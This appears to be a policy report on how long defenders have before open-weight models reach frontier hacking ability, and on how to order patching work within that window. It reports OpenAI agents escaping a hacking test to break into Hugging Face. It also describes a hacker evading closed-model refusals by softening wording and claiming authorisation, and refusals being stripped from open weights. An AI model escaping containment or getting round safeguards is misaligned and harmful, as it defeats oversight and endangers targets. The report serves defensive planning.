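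Anson Ho estimates that distillation reduces the computing a follower needs several-fold, but calls the evidence patchy. The smaller R1 models needed several times less initial training to reach a given score on hard science questions, and over 100 times less on a mathematics test. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its training method, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution.

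A follower that wants one narrow skill can also save much more by copying than one that needs broad ability. The smallest R1 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on the mathematics test, compared with 97% for R1 itself. On the science questions it scored only 34%, compared with 71.5%. The larger savings on narrow skills are bad for defenders if the skill is something like recognising a common type of software flaw. Copying probably helps less with long attacks, because models usually learn to reason across many situations through large amounts of trial and error, which a follower has to run at its own expense.

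Sceptics think that distillation's role in Chinese AI progress is exaggerated. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that training on frontier models' outputs is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that these outputs are the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that losing access would temporarily set back some companies, mostly independent ones, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert prefers the term "synthetic data" for most of what people now call distillation. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, takes a middle position in Just Security, calling distillation "part of the reason" for the rapid progress.

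These views are closer than they sound. By the earlier formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing is about ten months behind if effective computing grows 15-fold a year, and six months behind if it grows 100-fold. If distillation makes the follower's computing four times as effective, those lags fall to about four months and two and a half. Losing distillation would then set the follower back roughly four to six months, after which it would improve as fast as before. Such a one-off delay may matter little to a company's long-term prospects, but it could double the time that defenders have.

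Recent lag measurements by Epoch AI and others already reflect the months that distillation saves, because followers were distilling at the time. Subtracting those months would count them twice. An adjustment makes sense only if access to the leading model changes. Ho notes that developers could keep their strongest models private or limit them to selected customers, which would make distillation harder. Past lags may therefore underestimate the lag for a withheld model like Mythos Preview. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* agrees that restriction may slow followers down, but says that it "only buys time". Interconnected doubts that restriction would change much even temporarily, since not every Chinese company needs to distill.

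The benefit of withholding a model probably also shrinks as open-weight models improve. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes a newer pattern in which developers learn from strong open-weight models. This removes some of the need for Claude or GPT, and closing accounts cannot prevent it. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, also doubts that the US government's plans will deter Chinese companies from using American models. Defenders are safest assuming that withholding a model adds at most a few months to the lag, and not relying on any of that extra time for work that cannot be late.

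## How decisions on open release move the end of the window

Most criminals cannot steal a model's weights, so for them the window usually ends when a developer chooses to publish weights. A company that has caught up with the best closed models of a few months ago can publish its weights immediately, delay publication, weaken the model first or never publish it. Chinese companies tried several of these options in 2026, which gives a rough idea of how much time each option gives defenders.

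### Why nobody can undo a release

The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* showed 410,074 downloads in a single month and 37 compressed versions. Many of these downloads were probably automated, but an attacker needs only one surviving copy. The programming blog jyn.dev argues that if governments banned American and European sites from hosting such a model, it would reappear on file-sharing sites, and another developer would eventually release one just as capable. Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports, but such a licence deters only people who fear a lawsuit.

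Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection once the weights are public. The US company Thinking Machines publishes open-weight models, and its release policy, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, cites research that traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). Anyone with the weights can cancel that direction while leaving most of the model's other abilities nearly intact. A group called DealignAI did something similar to GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, and says the modified model refused nothing on a standard test of harmful requests.

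Sometimes an open-weight model has few safeguards to remove. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. Another nonprofit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of prompts that reliably defeated the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Uren describes a hacker of modest skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker toned down the wording, stressed that the work was authorised and carried on. But a closed model's developer can fix a weakness or close an account once it notices the problem, which isn't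 possible for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Holding back the weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after security assessments. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. According to Axios, Z.ai claimed that GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

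The two-week delay is about a tenth of the four to seven months by which AISI found open-weight models trailing in hacking. How much it helps depends on when a defender started. Suppose GLM-5.3 was equal to Claude Mythos Preview, which it nearly matched on ExploitBench. A partner that had access to Mythos Preview from 7 April and needed a month to learn the tool would have had 14 weeks before GLM-5.3 was announced, and the delay extended that to 16. A water company that joined in June and got its first useful results on 2 August would have had 12 days, and the delay more than doubled that to 26. A security partner that first got such a capability through Z.ai's own programme had two weeks at most.

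The delay was also barely longer than a normal gap between selling access to a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot took 11 days with Kimi K3 and 12 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The delay applied only to the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 a month and access through Z.ai's servers among the ways to use the model at launch. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, so an attacker who wanted them before the weights were released had to get past verification.

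A short delay can still give everyone else some warning. UK AISI and CAISI published their tests of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before its weights were due. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after its release. Defenders who learn two weeks ahead that a strong model is coming can at least make their most urgent repairs sooner.

Thinking Machines describes a way to hold weights back for longer while still giving people most of the benefits. The developer first gives a limited group access to the hosted model, then opens monitored access to everyone, and may also let customers retrain the model on the developer's machines. Retraining raises the potential for misuse, but the developer can still monitor what customers do and cut off their access. Thinking Machines says the developer should publish the weights only if the evidence supports it, but has not yet settled what evidence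 would be enough.

### Removing hacking material from training

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before releasing it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily during training. It traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

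Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with the hacking material left in. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. For each flaw, the model got the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code it chose. The version trained with the hacking material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

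The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19% but undid only a small part of the model's progress. The scores can be compared by converting them to odds, as CAISI does for its hacking scale. Kimi K3's odds of solving a task were 0.5 to 1. Without the removal, they would have risen to 9.5 to 1, and with it they rose to 4.3 to 1. If each doubling of the odds counts as an equal step, the removal cancelled about 27% of the gain. Moonshot published the two models' weights 100 days apart, so at that pace the removal set progress back about 27 days. This rough estimate comes from one internal test, but it suggests a delay of weeks.

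Defenders may have gained less than four weeks. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could use that model instead. The removal therefore kept the best score among downloadable models at 85.7% rather than 90.5%, a smaller difference than Moonshot measured between its own two versions. An attacker with enough money could also train the missing skills back into K3.1 Pro.

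Removing more training material might have a larger effect, but it would probably also damage the model's ordinary coding ability, because finding a flaw and fixing one require much the same knowledge. Thinking Machines expects removal to work better when a dangerous skill depends on specific facts in particular documents. It cautions that a model good at reasoning may work out what its developers left out.

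### Which models to compare a release with

Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It adds that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If this were a general rule, it would guarantee defenders a lag of only three months. Defenders who need two months to get useful results from a closed model would have a window of one month, plus the time attackers need to set up.

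Under a stricter rule, a developer compares the new model with those that people can already download. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could. They gave it biology tasks and a web browser, and separately trained it to solve hacking puzzles. The result was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology it was level with the best open-weight models or marginally ahead of them. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

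Thinking Machines applied a similar test to its Inkling models, including versions it had retrained to comply with harmful requests, and found no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. A release that passes such a test hardly moves the end of the window, because attackers already have an equally capable model. One weakness of the rule is that if several developers in turn each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, every release looks harmless, but the capabilities available for download still increase.

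### Versions that run at home

A model can also shorten some attackers' wait without being more capable than any before it, so Thinking Machines also asks whether a release makes a harmful ability easier to use. GLM-5.3-flash, for example, has 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for the full model, and jyn.dev puts the cost of hardware to run it at $5,000 to $15,000. An Apple desktop with enough memory starts at about $9,500. Someone who buys one no longer has to worry about a hosting company closing their account.

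The smaller model's hacking ability is less clear. jyn.dev had no scores for it and assumed it would do about as well as the full GLM-5.3 or slightly worse. That may be optimistic, since small models often do better on popular tests than on other work. If the assumption is right, an individual with $10,000 to spend waited only about as long as a criminal group that rents machines, and far less than the year or so that owners of a single gaming card have usually waited.

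Home hardware also limits how much an attacker can do. At the 30 tokens a second that jyn.dev expects from the Apple machine, the model would write about 2.6 million tokens a day, close to the limit AISI set for one attempt at one short task. An attempt would usually take less than a day, because much of that limit covers text the model reads, and it reads much faster than it writes. A patient individual could work through a list of targets this way, but a large campaign would still need many machines.

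### When several developers are close together

On 7 August, a week before Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That decision could keep Astra's level of ability away from attackers for longer. It had no effect on the lower level that GLM-5.3 had already reached. Restraint buys time only where nobody else is about to publish an equal model:

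end of window = earliest, across all developers, of (date of reaching the capability + time the weights are held back)

Suppose three developers' models reach a given level of hacking ability in months 5, 6 and 9. If only the leader withholds its weights, the window ends in month 6 instead of month 5, whether the leader waits two months or forever. If the runner-up also withholds its weights, the window lasts until month 9. Similarly, even if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, attackers would probably have gained an equal model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, about ten weeks after GLM-5.3's planned release. V4.1-Flash may have given them one sooner.

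One developer publishing its weights is enough to end the window. If four developers are at the same level and each independently has a 70% chance of withholding its weights, the chance that all four do so is 24%. Planners should therefore give little weight to one company's promise to hold back, unless that company is well ahead of every other developer that publishes weights.

### What governments can do

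A government can change this calculation because it can bind all its developers at once. The United States has mostly focused on closed models. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some of them for hacking risk but reportedly excludes open-weight models. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models. But American rules would not stop Chinese companies from publishing, and those companies have made most of the best open-weight models since 2024.

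Chinese rules could therefore do more to lengthen the window. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates or mutates malware and restrict tools that use AI to look for software flaws. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through an API, the standard way for customers' software to use a hosted model. If regulators treated publishing weights as an export, Chinese developers might have to keep their most capable hacking models on their own servers, which could delay foreign criminals longer than any company's voluntary delay has.

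It would be unwise to plan on a strict Chinese rule. The draft was still open for comment in late October, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Stanford's Graham Webster says existing Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. A planner could treat a strict rule as a separate scenario with its own probability, because it would delay most of the likely open-weight releases together.

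### The case against restriction

Some security experts think these efforts to slow the spread of hacking ability do more harm than good. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some wanted Anthropic to release Mythos Preview so that every defender could use it. The security researcher Joshua Saxe makes the fullest version of this argument in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026). He argues that what matters is who adopts a capability and how fast, and that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He thinks defenders also have more to gain, because a skilled team of attackers can already break into any organisation it chooses.

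On this view, restrictions do little to hinder attackers, who can download a model only months behind the frontier, strip out its refusals and train it further for hacking. Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where the developer's staff can monitor and block them. Stopping the spread would also require the United States and China to cooperate far better than they have on Taiwan, Iran or climate change. Saxe therefore wants American companies to make their strongest closed models widely available, with monitoring, and to publish stronger open-weight models too. Otherwise, companies in democracies may come to depend on Chinese models that run commands on their servers. Saxe considers that dependence a much greater danger than attackers' use of American weights.

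The evidence for the half of this proposal that concerns closed models is fairly good. Once attackers can download an equally capable model, withholding the closed one from defenders gains nothing. Before then, wide access helps if monitoring works, and Saxe is too confident that it does. The hacker in Uren's account relied on two closed models and met almost no resistance. Saxe also points out that attackers had not transformed their operations even after years of access to AI for phishing and other deception. But Saxe was writing on 1 July, before GLM-5.3 existed, and building exploits takes different skills from deceiving people. In August, researchers at the company Dream reported that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

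The argument for stronger open-weight models is harder to accept in full. Worry about dependence on China is a reason for American companies to match the best Chinese open-weight models, which would leave the end of the window roughly unchanged. It is a much weaker reason to surpass them, which would end the window sooner.

Open weights have already helped at least one defender in an emergency, when Hugging Face fell back on GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. The intruders were OpenAI agents that had escaped from a hacking test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier in hacking, so Hugging Face needed a model that would do the work, not the most capable one. A programme that gives vetted users a model with fewer refusals could have met that need, but only if Hugging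 Face had joined before the breach. Most organisations belong to no such programme, and for many of them an open-weight model will be the first strong tool they can use without asking permission.

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls Delangue's claim overstated and says a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. His argument is persuasive for defenders that move slowly. If the crew needs two weeks to set up a newly published model and the hospital needs two months, the hospital is exposed for about six weeks, however long the developer held the weights back. A longer delay helps only if the hospital or its software vendors can do something useful before the release. Papadatos objects to publishing dangerous capabilities, so his position is compatible with Saxe's proposal to give defenders monitored access to closed models first.

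## What software defence fits into the window

The time repairs take determines how much a hospital or its software vendors can do before attackers get an equal model. Fixing a software flaw has six stages: someone gains access to a capable model, finds the flaw, confirms it is real, writes a fix, and ships it in an update, which users then install. Users are safe only after the last stage, so all six must fit into the window. AI has made finding flaws far faster but has so far done little to speed up installation.

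| Stage | Examples of how long it takes |
|---|---|
| Gaining access | No wait for Anthropic's first partners, four and a half months for its ordinary business customers |
| Finding | 20 minutes for a first flaw in Firefox, two weeks for 22 |
| Confirming | About 1,000 findings a month in Anthropic's open-source work |
| Writing a fix | Two weeks on average for a serious open-source flaw |
| Shipping | 19 days (median) for Firefox, up to a month for most Windows fixes |
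| Installing | Up to 11 days on well-managed Windows computers, three months or more in most industrial sectors |

### Finding is fast and checking is slow

In February 2026, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, the model reported its first after 20 minutes and found 50 more inputs that crashed the program by the time researchers had checked and submitted that flaw. Within two weeks it had found 22 vulnerabilities. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025.

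Checking such findings takes much longer. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces each flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report. By late May, Mythos Preview had found 6,202 open-source software flaws that it rated high or critical, and people had assessed 1,752 of them. Anthropic reports that 91% of those were real, but only 62% were high or critical.

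The backlog has grown since. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the total at over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000 in six months. By 2 November the total was 37,966. At about 1,000 reviews a month, the rest would take more than two and a half years.

Some projects ask for unchecked reports to avoid waiting, and Anthropic had sent out nearly 5,000 of these, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). The projects' maintainers, many of whom are unpaid, then have to check the reports themselves, which can be a poor use of their time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview and found one low-severity flaw.

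Writing a fix for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The OpenJS Foundation, which handles security reports for many JavaScript projects, stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October so its volunteers could rest. It still published 34 flaws that September, its highest monthly total so far (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*).

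Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source maintainers fix flaws reported by outsiders. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. In the first weeks of Anthropic's open-source work, maintainers patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it reported. Much of the difference arises because a company can tell its own engineers to fix a flaw immediately, while an outside finder has to wait for a volunteer.

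### Glasswing and Daybreak

The first 50 or so partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were mostly information technology companies. IAPS pointed out at the time that they did not appear to include the big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell.

On 21 August, Anthropic widened access again after the June expansion, letting ordinary business customers use Claude Mythos 5 to scan their own code. Customers get a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot give the model other instructions, which makes misuse harder. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. But Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights a week later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) treats that model as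 comparable to Mythos Preview. If that is right, a customer who started scanning on 21 August had a window of about a week.

OpenAI's parallel programme, Daybreak, expanded on a similar schedule. In June, OpenAI gave approved defenders a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and let security companies build its models into their own products. It also started Patch the Planet, which helps open-source projects fix the flaws found in their code. More than 30 projects had signed up by then, including curl, Go and Python, according to ITPro. In August, OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers, one with general models for most defensive work and one with specialised hacking models.

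Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* that water companies, grid operators and local governments got $1 billion of subsidised access in September. That was five months after Glasswing began, so the organisations that take longest to install fixes were among the last to get help finding flaws.

It is hard to tell how much this has achieved. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. But partners mostly fix their own software without saying which model found the flaw, so outsiders can count only the open-source work. The security firm VulnCheck counted it in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed, and 15 of those were new since early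 September. The security expert Bruce Schneier had earlier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

VulnCheck's figure is too low because maintainers often publish a fix without replying to the report. KIberblick found 629 fixes on Anthropic's own dashboard. Dividing by all 37,966 findings is also misleading, since Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of them to maintainers. About 12% of the reported flaws therefore have a fix, which is still low, though many of the reports were recent. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and so has an interest in the subject, but it is right that flaws have been found faster than they have been fixed.

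OpenAI's totals are larger and harder to interpret. By June, reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings from its Codex Security tool as fixed, and software had detected over 500,000 more fixes, according to TestingCatalog. The automatic count may include code that developers changed for other reasons.

### What Mozilla did in a month

Mozilla gives the best public account of what a well-prepared team can do. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview found. Of these, 180 were high-severity, meaning ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate and 11 were low. Some of the 271 had been in the code for 15 or 20 years.

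Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws across all its April releases. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 itself, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third by older methods. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* shows 20 to 30 fixes a month through 2025 and 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026. That adds up to roughly 420 in the 14 months before April, which matches the headline of CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

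Mozilla was this fast partly because it had prepared with a weaker model. After Anthropic's reports in February, its engineers built a system around Opus 4.6 that searched one file at a time, ran test cases to prove each flaw, removed duplicates and passed the results to the right people. When Mythos Preview arrived, they only had to swap the models. Any defender can build such a system before getting access to a frontier model, which could save weeks at the start of the window.

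People still had to do much of the work. More than 100 contributed code, and Mozilla describes long days over several months. Few organisations could assign that many engineers to one program.

Fixing 180 high-severity flaws also doesn't mean that Mozilla prevented 180 attacks. An attacker usually needs to combine flaws to get through Firefox's several layers of protection, and Mozilla fixes dangerous-looking flaws without checking whether anyone could really use them. Some of the protection came from earlier design changes. Mozilla's logs record the models repeatedly trying one way out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer, and failing because Mozilla had already blocked that whole approach.

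Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that the flaws in a program like Firefox are finite and that defenders can now find them all. That may be right in the long run, but in October researchers at Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could break into Firefox using an unpublished flaw. Either six months of scanning had missed the flaw or newer code had introduced it. A program that changes every week needs continuous scanning, and Mozilla plans to check each change as it comes in.

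### When a fix reveals the flaw

An attacker can work out the flaw behind a security fix by comparing the old code with the new. Everyone who has not yet installed the fix is then at risk. The patch gap is the time between the fix becoming visible and the fix running on users' machines. For open-source software, it begins before the update is available, because developers usually make the change in public.

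Experts used to take days or weeks to work backwards from a fix to an exploit. In 2017, the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix that would have stopped it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much faster Anthropic's models can turn a fix into an exploit.

The first test used 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Each model got the change to the code, the old and new versions of the program and three attempts per flaw, with no internet access. For 14 of the 18 flaws, Mythos Preview produced a crash that proved it had located the flaw, taking 40 minutes or less for 13 of them. It built working exploits for eight flaws, while Opus 4.8 built two. Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. An attacker who had started on that first exploit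 when the fix for the flaw became public would have been ready 18 days before the repaired Firefox came out.

The second test used 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models had to work from the finished program. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. They cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, and no other model built any. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of them. Defenders who use those ratings to decide which fixes to install first may be relying on an estimate of what human attackers can do.

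Both tests leave out part of a real attack. The Firefox exploits didn't have to escape the browser's sandbox, and the Windows ones work only for someone who can already run programs on the computer. Attackers also need to find targets and avoid detection.

Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested complete attacks on Firefox using GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. The model received only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. It compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Visiting a web page was then enough to let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each attempt was limited to 48. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work.

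The six successes were not independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all needed the same unpublished flaw as well as a freshly fixed one. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder. The $1,000 figure excludes development costs, and the researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole. They spent about as much on Google Chrome and never broke in. The experiment shows that an open-weight model can exploit the patch gap in one major browser, but not that it can do so in every program. GLM-5.3 had far more time per attempt than Mythos Preview had in Anthropic's test, so the results do not show which model is better.

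Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If developers publish fixes evenly through the week and each goes into the next release, the average fix is public for three and a half days before users can get it, which is longer than GLM-5.3 needed. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and advise against fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

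Some fixes stay public for much longer without reaching users, because a project may repair its newest code but forget the older versions that people still run. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, notes that such omissions used to be very hard to find and are now very easy. Defenders can search for them with the same tools as attackers, so this search is a good early job for any project that supports several versions.

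### How quickly people install fixes

Browsers are close to the best case. Firefox downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to install them. For the 18 flaws in Anthropic's test, the median time between a fix becoming visible and its release was 19 days, though most of the move to weekly updates came later.

Well-managed office computers also get fixes fairly quickly. On its usual schedule, Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates automatically, offers a fix to 90% of an organisation's computers within seven days and requires them to restart by day 11. Xiao and colleagues give a typical range of many weeks to months for other business systems, including many servers. Hospitals and utilities, which cannot easily take their systems offline, are often slower still.

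Industrial equipment is the slowest to get fixes. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations by the security company TXOne Networks, which IAPS cites, only 15% installed fixes monthly or more often. Most sectors did so quarterly or less often. About half of the respondents blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and about half were worried about downtime. Some old equipment no longer gets fixes at all, so any flaws a model finds in it will go unrepaired.

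One program can fall into several of these groups. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The developers have fixed it, but each device stays vulnerable until its manufacturer passes on the fix and its owner installs it. Phone operating systems and router firmware also have patch gaps, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, November 2026).

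A half-life is a simple way to turn these speeds into a forecast. If half of the machines that still lack a fix install it every *h* days, then after *t* days

share still exposed = 2^(−t/h)

Suppose the window is six months. Finding and confirming the flaws takes a month, writing fixes takes two weeks, and shipping them takes 19 days, which leaves about four months for installing them. If the number of exposed machines halves every 30 days, about 6% are still exposed when the window closes, compared with about 63% if it halves every 180 days.

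The same calculation for other windows, again with two months for finding and fixing, gives:

| Half-life | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | 24-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30 days | 50% | 6% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90 days | 79% | 40% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 180 days | 89% | 63% | 31% | 8% |
| 1 year | 94% | 80% | 57% | 29% |

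For equipment that is patched slowly, faster installation helps more than faster discovery. In the six-month case with a half-life of 180 days, finding and fixing the flaws a month sooner cuts the exposed share from 63% to 56%. Halving the half-life instead cuts it to 40%. More powerful models mostly speed up finding and fixing flaws.

The formula underestimates how many machines are still exposed late in the process, because some never update. If 10% never do, the exposed share in the 30-day case is about 16% instead of 6%. Those machines are often ones nobody remembers owning, so making an inventory can matter as much as installing fixes faster.

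The table also covers only flaws that attackers have to find for themselves. Once they can work backwards from a published fix, they can build an exploit while defenders are still installing it. If that takes them two days, 95% of machines are still exposed when the exploit is ready with a patching half-life of 30 days, and 82% with a half-life of seven. This is a strong reason to fix old flaws early in the window, while attackers still find it hard to turn fixes into exploits.

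IAPS cites figures from the Zero Day Clock website that suggest attackers were already exploiting flaws sooner. The average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. The fall is partly an illusion because the average includes only exploited flaws, and a flaw disclosed in April 2026 could not yet have taken two years to be exploited. But the direction agrees with both experiments.

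### An order of work

The window lengths below are for planning, so a hospital that expects six months but must not finish late might use the three-month row. Each row assumes that the work in the rows above it has been done.

| Window | What can usually finish |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Scan and fix software that faces the internet, turn on automatic updates, require a second login step, disconnect what needs no connection |
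| 6 months | Scan the rest of the organisation's own code, get servers to update monthly or faster, rehearse emergency updates |
| 12 months | Update industrial equipment during planned shutdowns, separate it from office networks, verify or rewrite small critical components |
| 24 months | Rewrite larger components, replace the most exposed equipment that no longer gets fixes |

Only software that updates quickly will be mostly safe in three months, so it makes sense to begin there. The other jobs in the first row do not depend on any particular fix. Anthropic gives similar advice to people who run networks, adding secure default settings and thorough logs to help them notice intruders. A small organisation that writes no software should probably spend nearly all of a three-month window on these measures and leave the scanning to its suppliers.

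Six months is long enough to change how an organisation installs updates. A company that cuts the patching half-life of its servers from 90 days to 30 lowers the exposed share from 40% to 6%. The change also shortens the patch gap for every flaw found after the window. Rehearsals are useful because emergency fixes can arrive at inconvenient times. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports, for example, that the PHP flaws disclosed in October took two months of coordination before anyone could announce them.

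A plant that shuts down for maintenance every quarter has about four chances a year to install fixes, and the first may come before the fixes are ready. At the start of the window, the plant should therefore reserve time in its upcoming shutdowns, even though it won't yet know exactly what it will have to install.

A year is also long enough for some work that removes many flaws at once, such as formal verification. This means writing a computer-checked mathematical proof that, for every possible input, a program has a certain property, such as never reading memory it should not. Experts took about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel, but AI models can now write many such proofs, so small components are a realistic target. Code that opens files from strangers is a good place to start. A proof covers only the stated property, and a wrong assumption about the hardware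 or the surrounding software can still let an attacker in.

Rewriting code in a memory-safe language such as Rust is a more general remedy. Languages like C++ let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory by mistake, and Rust prevents most such errors. Xiao and colleagues consider this more durable than patching ever faster, because the code has fewer flaws to begin with. They also favour hardware and software protections that make whole types of attack fail. Models can help with the rewriting, and Anthropic lists it among the uses of Mythos Preview. But Mozilla, which led the early development of Rust, says it cannot stop everything to rewrite decades of C++, and Rust prevents only some types of flaw. Two years is probably enough to rewrite the most exposed parts of a large program, but rarely all of it.

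Replacing old equipment can take even longer, because the owner has to find the money, order the parts, test them and wait for a shutdown. A utility should start in the first month whether its window is 24 months or three, although it will not finish within three.

### When a job cannot finish in time

Defensive work that will finish after the window closes is still worth starting, because attacks will continue, but the deadline changes which parts to do first. Suppose a water company has 100 old controllers, can replace 20 a year and has a window of one year. If the 20 most important controllers serve half of its customers, replacing those first protects half of the customers by the end of the window, whereas replacing the oldest first may protect only a fifth.

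The other 80 controllers need temporary protection. The company can take them off any network that leads to the internet, limit who can send them commands, watch the traffic for anything unusual and make sure staff can run the pumps by hand. None of this removes the flaws, but an attacker then needs more than a good exploit. Models can also help monitor for attacks. At one Glasswing bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone broke into a customer's email account.

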